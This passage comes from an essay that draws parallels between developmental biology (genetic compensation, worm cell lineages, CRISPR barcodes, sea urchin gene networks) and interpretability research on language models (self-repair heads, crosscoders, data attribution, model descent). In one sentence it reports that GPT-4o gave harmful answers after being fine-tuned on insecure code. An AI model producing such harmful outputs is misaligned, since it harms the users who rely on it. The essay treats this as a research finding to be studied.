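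*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) showed that the breakdown of the mutated gene's faulty RNA triggers compensation, rather than the absence of its protein. The compensation continued when the researchers gave mutants working RNA for the missing protein. Cells routinely destroy faulty RNA, and when the researchers blocked this process, the compensation disappeared. They could also trigger it in normal embryos by injecting RNA that breaks down quickly. The genes that become more active tend to have sequences similar to the mutated one, which makes them more likely to be suitable substitutes.

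This suggested that researchers could avoid triggering compensation by deleting the whole gene, or the stretch of DNA that starts its expression, so that there is no faulty RNA to break down. Fish without any *egfl7* gene compensated less and had pronounced vessel defects. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, have since identified a protein, ILF3, that connects the breakdown of RNA to the activity of related genes. Removing ILF3 weakened the compensation in mouse and human cells. This kind of compensation may not be universal, though. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* found no evidence of it in wild yeast.

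### Self-repair in language models

Ablating part of a trained network is more like a temporary knockdown than a mutation, because the weights stay fixed. But the other components can compensate for the missing part within a single run. In 2023 Kevin Wang's group found "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and Thomas McGrath's group called a similar response in other heads the Hydra effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found such self-repair on ordinary text in several models, although it was noisy and seldom complete.

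The standard example is a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Gong and colleagues measured the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged 2.57 on such sentences. Three heads contribute most to the right name. Removing all three lowered the difference only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

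To find the backups, Gong and colleagues use the same idea as a modifier screen. They remove the known heads first and then calculate, for each remaining head,

growth = its effect when the known heads are gone − its effect in the intact network

This method takes two tests per candidate, or about 2,000 for 1,000 parts. The score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact network. Removing three other heads first, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the network is damaged. But the method only works if someone already knows the main heads. It also predicted repair much less well in a broader set of tests, where its rank agreement with independent measurements averaged only 0.12 (1 is perfect).

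A part that partly cancels the main one may also look like a backup. Suppose one component adds 10 to a score, and another always subtracts 30% of whatever the first adds, for a total of 7. Someone who removes the first component and assumes that the second still subtracts 3 expects a total of −3. The actual total is 0, because the second component now subtracts nothing. The 3-point difference can look like the effect of a backup, although no part has taken over the first component's work.

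Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. They tested it by weakening a signal in steps instead of removing it all at once. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while a counterweight should respond in proportion:

contribution = baseline + gain × strength of the signal

In four models classifying statements as true or false, 68 of the 81 components examined had a gain clearly different from zero. The gain was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested behaved the same way.

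Gong and colleagues call their backup heads dormant, but those heads already contributed 0.57 before anything was removed, and they responded more strongly as more of the main heads were removed. That fits a gradual response better than a switch. Either way, an ablation score understates how much the removed part contributed.

Researchers can prevent this compensation by freezing other components, which means holding them at the values they had in the intact network. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and froze the eight backups, the score difference fell by a further 0.57. Geneticists can block one compensating gene or one route of compensation, but they cannot hold every other gene in an embryo at its normal level. Because freezing creates an artificial situation, it is useful for finding what a part normally contributes but not for predicting how the network will behave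 without it.

### Redundancy in larger models

Some evidence suggests that larger models have more backups. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes work with Pamela Rivière on how models distinguish the meat in "marinated lamb" from the animal in "friendly lamb". They found attention heads that link the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, then ablated these heads at many points in training. The ablations had no effect before the model had learned the distinction. Afterwards, they made the model worse at the task but did not eliminate the ability, particularly in larger models, where several heads did similar work.

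Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found the opposite when they measured how much damage a model repairs. They tested six Pythia models, all trained on the same text, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing the same number of heads does different amounts of damage in different models, so they compared the models at an equal loss of 0.5 points. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, recovered the whole loss and ended slightly above its original score. The largest, with 12 billion weights, remained about 0.38 points below its original score.

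Much of the difference came from heads that suppress the answer the model is about to give. These heads reduce the final score difference by about 25% in the smallest model but only about 5% in the largest, so the largest has much less suppression to release when another part fails. The other heads also compensated less in the larger models.

Both findings can be right, since they concern different tasks. A head in a large model may also contribute only a small share of the computation, so removing it has little effect even if nothing replaces it. Gupta and colleagues removed this advantage of large models by making the damage equal. A small ablation effect in a large model is therefore not enough to show that the model has a backup.

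### Parts with several roles

Pleiotropy, the use of one gene for several roles, also hides what a gene does. Most of the segmentation genes from the fly screen have other uses later, often in the nervous system. The gap gene *Krüppel*, for example, is active again in the tubules that serve as the insect's kidneys. If an embryo dies because its segments are wrong, researchers cannot learn from it what the gene would have done in the tubules.

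Geneticists deal with this by breaking the gene in only some of an animal's cells. *A Systematic Screen for Tube Morphogenesis and Branching Genes* describes a search for genes that shape a fly larva's air tubes. About 40% of the lines produced no mutant larvae old enough to examine, presumably because the mutations killed them earlier. For these lines the researchers made mosaics, animals in which only some cells carry the mutation, so that they would live long enough for their tubes to form.

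The same thing is easier in a network. Researchers can ablate a neuron while the network reads one text and leave it alone for the next, or ablate it at a single token. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, they can measure its effect on each separately. But they have to know to test both, because someone who tests only pictures of cats will conclude that it is a cat neuron. Removing a feature instead of a whole neuron would be more precise, if the sparse autoencoder has found features the model uses.

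Sometimes a part's roles are more closely related than they look. The fly uses *folded gastrulation* at several stages and in several tissues, and Wieschaus suggests that it makes cells change shape each time, whatever the reason for the change. Rivière and Trott found something similar when they varied their sentences. In the smallest models, the heads that seemed to identify the meaning of "lamb" did poorly when the helpful word appeared elsewhere in the sentence, so they may just have been attending to the previous word. Heads in larger models did better with such changes and may do something more general, such as connecting a noun to the words that describe it.

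## Tracing where each structure came from

Removing a part can show whether an embryo needs it, but not where the part came from. To find that out, biologists trace lineage, the record of which cell descends from which. A cell's lineage is different from its fate, which is what it normally becomes, and from the cause of that fate. Suppose a cell divides, and one daughter becomes a neuron while the other becomes muscle. Knowing their shared lineage and their fates doesn't explain why they became different. The cause could be an uneven division or a signal from a neighbouring cell.

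### Every cell of a worm

Biologists began tracing the cell lineages of nematode worms in the nineteenth century, using embryos they had killed and preserved at different ages. They could easily lose track of a cell between one preserved embryo and the next. One researcher, zur Strassen, mixed up the head and tail ends and so mistook one cell for another.

In *The Embryonic Cell Lineage of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, Sulston, Schierenberg and colleagues (1983) completed the cell lineage for one species by watching living embryos through a microscope. Many laboratories had tried to do this with photographs and failed, according to The Scientist, so Sulston drew the cell nuclei by hand, using red for the top, green for the middle and black for the bottom. The observer's short-term memory limited how many cells he could follow in one embryo, but the embryos were so alike that he could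 recognise a cell in a new embryo by the pattern around it and carry on from there. The hardest part came after about 450 minutes, when the embryo starts to rotate continually inside the egg. The group saw every event at least twice, or once on each side if it happened on both sides of the body.

The embryo produces 671 cells, of which 113 die in a hermaphrodite and 111 in a male. Most of the cells that die do so 20 to 30 minutes after they form, without obviously specialising. But two cells in the tail die only after they fuse and make a bundle of filaments in its tip. Sulston and Horvitz (1977), in *Post-embryonic Cell Lineages of the Nematode, Caenorhabditis elegans*, had already followed the divisions after hatching, which increase the number of nuclei outside the gonad from about 550 to about 810 in an adult hermaphrodite or 970 in an adult male.

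The divisions, deaths and final cell types in the embryo are essentially the same in every worm. A cell's exact position varies somewhat, but it has the same neighbours at the same time. This makes experiments on the worm unusually easy to interpret. A researcher who kills one cell can use the lineage to predict exactly which cells should be missing from the larva, so even a few animals can give a clear result. Biologists could also recognise mutants with a few extra cells. By 1983 one of Sulston's colleagues had isolated mutants in which the programmed deaths do not happen, which let biologists see what the cells that normally die would have become.

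The lineage also showed that closely related cells often do unrelated jobs. Only two tissues, the intestine and the cells that produce eggs and sperm, each come from a single cell that makes nothing else. Three neurons in the worm's pharynx, or throat, are sisters of muscle cells.

The lineage could not show whether each cell follows an internal programme or responds to its neighbours. It would be the same every time in either case, because each cell has the same neighbours in every embryo. Sulston and colleagues therefore killed particular cells with a laser. When they killed a cell that would have made muscle, the larva had a gap in its muscles that no other cell filled. They also studied two similar cells, one of which normally survives in the head while the other dies. The second cell died even when they had removed its partner's line of descent, so its death did not depend on the partner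 having already taken the position.

They found two exceptions, both in pairs of cells that meet at the midline of the body. In each pair, one cell could take over its partner's role if the partner was missing. The experiments also shared a weakness with Roux's work on frogs, because a killed cell usually stayed in the embryo, inert, and might have stopped other cells from replacing it. The group thought the evidence for internal programmes was strong in some later lineages, but left open what happens before the embryo has about 50 cells. They also mentioned unpublished experiments by James Priess in which certain late cell divisions and deaths depended on unrelated cells.

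Many embryos are far more flexible than the worm's. Each of Driesch's separated sea urchin cells formed a whole larva, including cell types that cell would not have produced in an intact embryo. When cells adjust to their neighbours like this, one animal's cell family tree may not predict another's, so biologists have to compare many trees. Most animals also have too many cells to follow by eye. Shapiro (2018), in *On the journey from nematode to human*, wrote that nobody yet knew the full cell lineage of any laboratory animal more complex than *C. elegans*.

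### Family trees written in DNA

Biologists now make cells record their own ancestry. They add a short stretch of DNA, called a barcode, to an animal's genome, along with molecular machinery that alters the barcode at random as cells divide. Each alteration is permanent, and a cell passes it on to all its descendants. Researchers then read the barcodes from thousands of cells and work out which are most closely related.

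Suppose the barcode has three sites. Letters stand for different edits and dashes for sites that are still blank.

| Cell | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | a | c | – |
| Q | a | c | e |
| R | a | – | f |
| S | b | – | – |

P, Q and R share edit a, so they probably descend from one cell that acquired it. S cannot descend from that cell, because edits are permanent and S has b at the same site. P and Q also share c, which R lacks, so they share a more recent ancestor with each other than with R. The family tree is therefore (((P, Q), R), S), where the innermost brackets hold the closest relatives. The edits e and f each occur in only one cell, so they don't help determine how the four are related.

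The first such method, GESTALT, appeared in 2016. Several reviews describe it, including *CRISPR Technology and Its Emerging Applications*. According to *High-throughput dense reconstruction of cell lineages*, the researchers used a ten-site barcode in zebrafish and recovered thousands of edits from adult organs. The lineage trees built from these edits matched relationships that biologists already knew and showed that a few early cells had often produced a large share of an organ.

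The speed of editing matters a great deal. If a barcode has 20 sites, and each blank site has a chance p of changing in each generation of cells, then

expected new edits in generation g = 20 × p × (1 − p)^(g − 1)

With p at 1%, there are about 0.2 new edits per generation, so most divisions leave no trace. With p at 50%, there are 10 in the first generation but 0.02 in the tenth, because almost every site has already changed. With p at 10%, there are 2 in the first generation and still 0.8 in the tenth.

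Some newer recorders write their edits in order, from one end of a stretch of DNA to the other, which helps rule out coincidental matches. If two cells have different edits in the second position but the same edit in the third, the match must be accidental, because the cells' ancestors had already separated when the third edit appeared. *Assessing the inference of single-cell phylogenies and population dynamics* (Pilarski, Stadler and Seidel, 2026) tested ordered and unordered recorders on simulated families of cells. On a scale where 0 means a perfect tree, the typical error was about 0.2 for unordered edits and 0.1 for ordered ones. But the ordered recorder had 100 sites and the unordered one only 20, so order may not explain the whole difference.

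Cell deaths are harder to recover. Sulston could watch each cell die, but researchers who use barcodes can read them only from cells present at the end, so a branch that has died out leaves no barcode of its own. When Pilarski and colleagues simulated cells that divided in step, as they do in many early embryos, and sometimes died, their method consistently underestimated the death rate.

The largest result so far comes from mice. *Comprehensive Lineage Tracing Maps the Landscape of Cell Fate Decisions*, a 2026 preprint, describes lineage trees for more than 1.5 million cells from 16 embryos between 7.5 and 10 days old. The trees resolve about 75% of cell divisions, and the researchers also measured the cells' gene expression. They found that the overall pattern of descent was very similar across embryos, although mouse cells can develop differently if disturbed.

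Statistical methods are improving too. *SciPhy* uses the order of edits to estimate when each division happened and how uncertain the tree is. The 2025 review *Advances in CRISPR‐Cas9 in lineage tracing of model animals* reports that most lineage tracing is still done in worms, zebrafish and mice, with little in larger mammals. Zimmer (2024) reported in The New York Times that Jay Shendure's group was trying to make a "recorder mouse", whose 10 billion cells would each record their experiences as well as their divisions. Such a record could show that a signal reached a cell before the cell changed, but biologists would still need to block the signal to find out whether it caused the change.

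### Following a feature through training

Researchers can trace some kinds of history in a neural network, such as how a feature changes from one checkpoint to the next. The network's parts have no lineage in the strict sense, though, because nothing in it divides as cells do.

It is hard to tell whether a feature at one checkpoint is the same feature at another. Researchers could train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and compare the features, but an apparent change in the model might come from the autoencoders instead. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features.

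Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained one sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint of a model with 12 billion weights and applied it to earlier checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of the concepts it learned were active in the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active by the end. The final figure is partly a result of the method, which looks only for features that exist at the end. It would miss a feature that formed early and then disappeared, just as an anatomist who studied only larvae would miss the worm's 113 dead cells.

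Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, avoided this with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features from many checkpoints at once. They applied it to the middle layers of two language models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each token, the crosscoder takes in the activity from 32 checkpoints and calculates a single list of feature activations. It then uses that list to reconstruct the activity at every checkpoint:

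activity at checkpoint t ≈ sum over all features of (activation × direction at checkpoint t), plus a constant

A feature has the same activation on a given token at every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own direction for the feature, which is a list of numbers. The length of this direction measures how strong the feature is at that checkpoint. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on the word "jump", and its direction has lengths of 0, 0.5 and 3 at three successive checkpoints. It contributes 0, 1 and 6 to the reconstructed activity, so the feature was absent at first and grew stronger during training. The crosscoder's loss penalises unnecessary length, which pushes the length close to zero wherever the feature is absent.

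To check this measure, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect each feature from the model's activity at each checkpoint. The classifiers made fewer errors when a feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length.

Some features were present before training began. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then faded gradually. This fits Heap and colleagues' finding that untrained networks also yield recognisable features, and it gives researchers a way to separate those features from the ones that training produced. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as one would expect if induction depends on previous-token features. Features that another language model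 judged more complex also tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features.

Once a feature had formed, it usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. But an ability could persist while the features behind it changed. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model must connect the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". A feature for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that detect the phrase between the subject and the verb and where that phrase ends. The features that contributed most to choosing the right verb changed during training. Removing a few dozen of the most important features was enough to disrupt the ability.

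A feature's identity is less certain than a cell's. Around step 1,000, most features changed direction so much that their earlier and later directions were nearly unrelated. The crosscoder still counts them as the same features because they respond to the same text. If a network replaced one mechanism with another that responded to the same text, the crosscoder could therefore show the two as one continuous feature. Ge and colleagues argue that the crosscoder is unlikely to merge features that respond to different things, since this would make its reconstructions worse, but they found that it occasionally splits one feature into several. They tested it on only one family of models and on fairly simple tasks.

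### Which data caused a behaviour

The history of a structure in a network also includes the training data that shaped it. In training data attribution, researchers try to find which examples are most responsible for something a model does. Biderman and colleagues point out that the answer depends on what researchers hold fixed, and that published work often confuses two versions of the question.

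A training example's influence can be defined in two ways. The first is its effect on a particular model, given the actual order of the training data. The second is its average effect across hypothetical training runs with the data shuffled. The two differ because examples that come later in training tend to have more influence on the finished model.

Suppose training has four stages, and an example adds 8 points to some score when the model sees it. With each later stage, half of the remaining effect is lost. An example in the first stage ends up contributing 1 point, and examples in the following stages contribute 2, 4 and 8. Now suppose that the data include two equally useful documents, one in the first stage and one in the last. In the actual run, the early document is responsible for 1 point and the late one for 8. If the data were shuffled, each document would be equally likely to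 land in any stage, so each would contribute

(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) ÷ 4 = 3.75 points

on average. Both answers are correct. Someone investigating why an existing model behaves as it does needs the figures for the actual run, while a developer choosing data for the next model needs the average.

Real training is less tidy than this. In the first tests, the order of the training text seemed to make no difference to how readily models memorised it. Later studies with better methods found that models memorise text more readily when they see it later in training. Biderman and colleagues also describe evidence that models take in text most readily when they are 10 to 20% of the way through training. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, much as disabling a gene may change nothing when it has a backup.

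Data attribution is closer to an ablation than to tracing a cell lineage. Lineage tracing identifies the one cell that divided to produce another, but a training example's influence depends on what would have happened without it. Millions of examples may also contribute to a single behaviour. The most direct test is to remove a whole category of data and train again, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text relevant to biological weapons, but this is expensive for a large model.

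### Models that descend from other models

Cell division has a fairly close counterpart in the copying of whole networks. Developers often copy a trained model's weights and train the copy further, for example to turn a model that only continues text into a chatbot. Several copies can start out identical and then diverge, as sister cells do. The developer normally knows which model came from which, so tracing the lineage doesn't require a barcode.

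Researchers need to know which traits a model inherited and which it acquired. Crosscoders can help here too, and Ge and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used them to compare a model with its chatbot version. A feature that is strong in the chatbot but close to zero in its parent probably formed during the further training. Biderman and colleagues mention recent evidence that biases from a model's original training survive further training. Even a new behaviour may depend on inherited traits, as GPT-4o's harmful answers after training on insecure code probably did.

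Descendants of one model can differ even when they receive the same further training. In her essay in The Gradient, Saphra describes a project in which text classifiers trained with different random seeds fell into distinct groups that handled unfamiliar text differently. Training may have trapped each model in one of several types of solution, or one group might have consisted of slower models that would eventually have joined the other. The finished models alone could not settle which was true, so Saphra and her co-authors examined earlier checkpoints. They found that models near the centre of a group became more firmly attached to it as training continued, though some others moved to the better group.

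### Saphra's case for history

Saphra told Quanta Magazine that most interpretability researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. A researcher might find that raising the activity of one neuron makes a model produce more French. This helps explain how the model produces French, but not why it came to use that neuron. Saphra thinks researchers need to know why if they want to predict the model's behaviour.

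Saphra's main worry is that a plausible explanation of a finished structure may be wrong. Her essay gives the example of the prinia, an African bird whose females each lay eggs with their own pattern of swirls and speckles. European scientists assumed that the patterns were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed instead that they help a bird tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Later observations supported him. For instance, when birds that suffer from such parasites spread to islands without them, their eggs lose the intricate markings over many generations.

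Researchers can make the same kind of mistake about leftover structures in a network. Saphra's favourite example is the neuron that responds strongly to only one class of image. A common measure of this selectivity is

selectivity = (a − b) ÷ (a + b)

where a is the neuron's average response to the class it responds to most, and b is its average response to the other classes. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. One that responds equally to everything scores 0.

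By 2018 researchers had found that removing class-selective neurons from a trained network often did little harm. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why these neurons form at all. They trained a standard image classifier for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, but did not disappear. It stayed high in the last group of layers, where a classifier has to separate the classes anyway.

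The researchers also removed neurons at different points in training. Removing the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, although this was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. Removing random neurons did even more damage at every point, so the selective ones were never the most important neurons in those layers.

They then added a penalty on selectivity to the loss. With a strong penalty from the start, the network remained clearly less accurate. When the same penalty began after one to five epochs, the network did almost as well as normal. When they applied it from the start but removed it after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover.

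The selective neurons in the finished network therefore look like leftovers, at least outside the last layers. They resemble the two cells that build the worm's tail filaments, except that the worm gets rid of those cells after the filaments are built. Sulston and colleagues thought much of the worm's lineage consisted of leftovers from evolution, which they called "developmental fossils".

It is less certain that the network needs these neurons early on. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that the neurons provide a crude shortcut while the network still behaves almost like a much simpler one, but they did not establish how this would help later learning. Forcing the neurons to be more selective did not help, and large increases in selectivity made the network worse. The strong penalty may also have disrupted the first epoch in some other way. Ranadive and colleagues cite earlier work in which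 corrupting the training labels at the start also did lasting damage, so early training may simply be easy to disturb.

These results also complicate Saphra's remark to Quanta Magazine that networks improve when researchers prevent selective neurons from forming. She seems to have had in mind *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), which introduced the penalty. In one network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. In another, reducing it by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2 points. These networks were smaller than those in the 2023 study, and the penalties were weaker than the one that did the most damage there. A mild penalty from the start also made little difference in the 2023 study. Preventing selectivity can therefore help, hurt or do nothing, depending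 on the network and how strongly researchers suppress it.

### Testing a mechanism without its history

Critics of Saphra's position can reply that researchers can test what a mechanism does now without knowing where it came from. People knew that hearts pump blood long before they knew how hearts evolved, and she accepts this in The Gradient. She also accepts that watching a model train cannot establish causes without experiments. Some of the evidence about the prinia doesn't require history either, since comparing living species is enough to show that birds targeted by parasites tend to have more individually distinctive egg markings than others.

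The selective neurons are also a good example for the critics. Five years before anyone traced their origin, researchers had evidence that a trained network could do without them. A leftover structure might also acquire a new use, so we can't tell from its history whether the network uses it now.

However, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, removing a neuron from a trained network cannot show whether the network had to develop it in the first place. The network's training history can help answer that. Saphra's position is too strong when applied to what a structure does in a finished network, because researchers can often test that directly. But she is right about why a structure formed and whether training depended on it, since no test of the finished classifier could have shown that suppressing selectivity matters mainly in the first epoch.

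## Wiring diagrams of genes and of network components

To understand how dozens of genes together turn one kind of cell into another, biologists need to know which genes control which. Knowing that a gene matters, or which cells descend from which, is not enough. Biologists have worked out these control relationships most fully for the purple sea urchin, largely through the work of Eric Davidson's laboratory. The best-studied part of its gene regulatory network covers the first 30 hours after fertilisation, when the embryo sets aside the cells that will form its gut, its skeleton and some other internal tissues.

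### Finding the links

The sea urchin's genome sequence, published in 2006, gave researchers hundreds of candidate genes for transcription factors and signals. They measured when and where each gene was active and kept those whose activity varied between places or times, as Martik and colleagues describe. At first they left out genes that were active everywhere, because these seemed less likely to make cells differ.

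Researchers then blocked one gene at a time and measured the activity of the others. Oliveri, Tu and Davidson did this for the cells that build the larva's skeleton (*Global regulatory logic for specification of an embryonic cell lineage*, 2008), using morpholinos to stop the cells from making each gene's protein. If blocking gene A lowers the activity of gene B, then A normally activates B, perhaps through other genes. If B's activity rises, A normally represses it. Blocking each of 50 genes and measuring the other 49 tests 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible effects.

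These experiments don't show which effects are direct. Suppose A activates B, and B activates C. Blocking A lowers the activity of both B and C, but it would also do so if A activated each of them directly. Blocking B shows that C depends on B, but A might still have its own direct link to C.

To find out, researchers copy the DNA that controls C, join it to a gene whose product is easy to detect, and inject the combination into eggs. They check that the product appears where C is normally active, then change the few letters of DNA that protein A attaches to. If the product disappears although A is still present, A acts on C directly. If nothing changes, A probably works through B.

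One of the first genes that biologists studied this way was *endo16*, which is active in the sea urchin's gut. In *How Does the Regulatory Genome Work?*, Istrail and Peter describe its control DNA, a stretch of 2,300 letters with more than 30 attachment sites for 13 transcription factors. The sites fall into seven groups. The group nearest the gene can activate it in the early gut, but not if researchers destroy the site for a protein called Otx. This group also multiplies the effect of its neighbour by about four. Four other groups keep *endo16* off outside the gut, and they work only when the nearest group is present. A single arrow in a network diagram can therefore stand for a complicated mechanism.

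In *Robustness and Accuracy in Sea Urchin Developmental Gene Regulatory Networks*, Ben-Tabou de-Leon (2016) considers the network's direct links highly reliable because researchers have tested the control DNA of many of its genes.

Inferring the links from normal embryos, by looking for genes whose activity rises and falls in a related way, would be much quicker. Zhang, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Developmental gene regulatory network connections predicted by machine learning from gene expression data alone*. In their best test, on 38 genes, their program found 62 of the 76 known links, or 82%, but it proposed 850 links in total. Since 38 genes have at most 38 × 38 = 1,444 possible links, a random list of 850 would include about 45 of the known ones. Some of the program's other 788 proposals may be real, because the known network is incomplete, but finding out which would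 take perturbations.

### The double-negative gate

The larval skeleton comes from micromeres, small cells that form at one end of the embryo when it divides from 8 cells into 16. Biologists knew that micromeres make a protein called Pmar1, and that Pmar1 leads to the activation of the genes that start the skeleton programme. They also knew that Pmar1 is a repressor, which shuts genes off. They concluded that it must be shutting off a second repressor, one that keeps the skeleton genes off in the rest of the embryo. *A missing link in the sea urchin embryo gene regulatory network* (2007) identified this second repressor as HesC. The arrangement is called a double-negative gate, and two rules describe it:

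HesC = NOT Pmar1

skeleton genes = NOT HesC

The second rule assumes that something else in the cell is ready to activate the skeleton genes once HesC is gone.

| Pmar1 | HesC | Skeleton genes | Where this should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | on | Micromeres in a normal embryo |
| off | on | off | Other cells in a normal embryo, and all cells if Pmar1 is missing |
| off | off | on | Other cells if HesC is missing |
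| on | on | off | Micromeres forced to make HesC despite Pmar1 |

Removing Pmar1 should therefore leave the embryo without skeleton cells, while removing HesC should activate the skeleton genes everywhere. Removing one of the skeleton genes, such as *alx1*, should disrupt later steps but leave Pmar1 and HesC unchanged, because no link in the gate leads back to them.

The HesC prediction is the most informative because it concerns cells outside the micromeres, which have no Pmar1. Removing HesC from those cells would do nothing if Pmar1 activated the skeleton genes itself, but blocking HesC made every cell in the embryo express micromere genes. Supplying Pmar1 everywhere had the same effect. *RAS-independent ERK activation by constitutively active KSR3 in non-chordate metazoa* describes how an embryo with Pmar1 in every cell turns into a ball of migrating cells. Removing Pmar1 is harder because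 sea urchins have several copies of its gene. Researchers instead gave embryos an altered version of the protein that probably counteracts the normal one, and the skeleton cells failed to form.

The timing fits less well. In two species of sea urchin, *alx1* and another gene from the skeleton programme, *delta*, become active in the future skeleton cells while those cells still contain as much HesC RNA as the rest of the embryo. The HesC RNA disappears from them only a few hours later, so its loss cannot be what first activates the two genes. Cell size also seems to matter. When researchers used a detergent to make the embryo's cells divide evenly, *pmar1* became active as usual, but only about a third of the embryos had detectable *alx1* activity at the stages when it is normally strong. Pmar1 may shut off another, unidentified repressor, or a separate mechanism may activate the genes and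 the loss of HesC may help keep them active.

Biologists still use the gate to explain how the skeleton programme starts. *From Genes to Gonads* (Rodríguez and Olmos, 2026) presents it as part of one of the most thoroughly validated networks in animal biology, though it notes that pencil urchins lack the gate. But the example shows that a diagram can correctly predict what happens when researchers remove a gene and still be wrong about the normal order of events, because a truth table doesn't include timing.

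### Running the network as a program

Davidson's first mathematical models, in the 1990s, used equations for continuously changing amounts of each protein. According to Deichmann's *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis* (2023), nobody had measured most of the rates and concentrations these equations required. Davidson therefore turned to a Boolean model, which treats every gene as either on or off.

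Perturbation experiments supply the rules for such a model. If blocking either A or B sharply reduces the activity of C, the rule is C = A AND B. If either A or B alone is enough to activate C, the rule is C = A OR B. Each rule also has a delay, because a cell needs time to make enough of one protein to affect the next gene.

A circuit of three genes shows how the model runs. The Delta signal activates *gcm*, *gcm* activates *gatae*, and *gatae* activates *six1/2*. The proteins from *gcm* and *six1/2* can then keep *gcm* active together, so its rule is

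*gcm* = Delta signal OR (Gcm AND Six1/2)

If each step takes one hour, the effect needs three hours to travel around the loop. If the signal lasts four hours, the loop is already working when the signal stops, and all three genes stay on. If the signal lasts only one hour, the genes switch on briefly and go off again. In the embryo, as the cells next to the skeleton cells divide, some stay in contact with the source of Delta and become pigment cells. Others lose contact before the loop can sustain itself, so *gcm* goes off and those cells become gut.

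Peter, Faure and Davidson (2012), in *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development*, turned the whole early network into a model of this kind. It covered about 50 genes in four regions of the embryo and calculated which genes were on in each region every hour for 30 hours, or about 6,000 on-or-off values (50 × 4 × 30). The researchers specified which factors the mother supplies in the egg and which regions touch each other at each time, and the rules determined the rest.

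The Node's *The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012) reports that the model matched the observed activity of 33 genes with two exceptions. The model activated *brn1/2/4*, a gene for a transcription factor, in a region where it is normally off, and kept the signalling gene *wnt8* on for too long. Both genes probably have controls that nobody had found yet. Davidson's *Brief Notes on the Meaning of a Genomic Control System for Animal Embryogenesis* (2014) states that such a network can contain enough information to predict all of the spatial and almost all of the temporal changes in this phase. This is a slight overstatement, because the error with *brn1/2/4* was spatial.

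Peter and colleagues used a delay of about three hours for nearly every link. Researchers had calculated this delay years earlier from how fast sea urchin cells make RNA and protein at 15°C, so it was not chosen to make the model fit. With a delay of four hours, the model's timing for many genes was badly wrong.

The match with normal embryos is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers wrote the rules partly from observations of normal gene activity. But the match was not guaranteed, because each gene had only one rule, which had to be right in all four regions at every hour. The result shows that the known links are nearly enough to account for the pattern.

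Perturbations were a harder test of the model. When the researchers removed *delta* from the model's skeleton cells, *gcm* and *gatae* stayed off in the neighbouring region and several gut genes came on there instead, as in real embryos. The model also predicted changes in two other genes that nobody had yet examined in embryos without Delta. These predictions were a better test, because results that nobody had seen could not have influenced the model's rules.

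The researchers also imitated an experiment by Sven Hörstadius that resembled Mangold's organizer graft. He had moved micromeres to the opposite end of a sea urchin embryo, where they caused a complete second gut to form. In the model, the researchers gave cells at that end the maternal factors that normally produce micromeres. The surrounding cells formed three rings, one with the gene activity of mesoderm (the tissue next to normal micromeres) and two with that of gut.

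The model predicted which genes each region uses. In his lecture slides, Davidson proposed this kind of prediction as the test of whether a network model is complete. The model could not have predicted the shape of a second gut, because it did not include cell movement or tissue mechanics, and it stopped before gastrulation, when the gut folds inward.

### How attribution graphs work

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic drew wiring diagrams of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports what they found, and its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method and tests it on a smaller model with 18 layers. Each diagram, called an attribution graph, shows how features contributed to one output.

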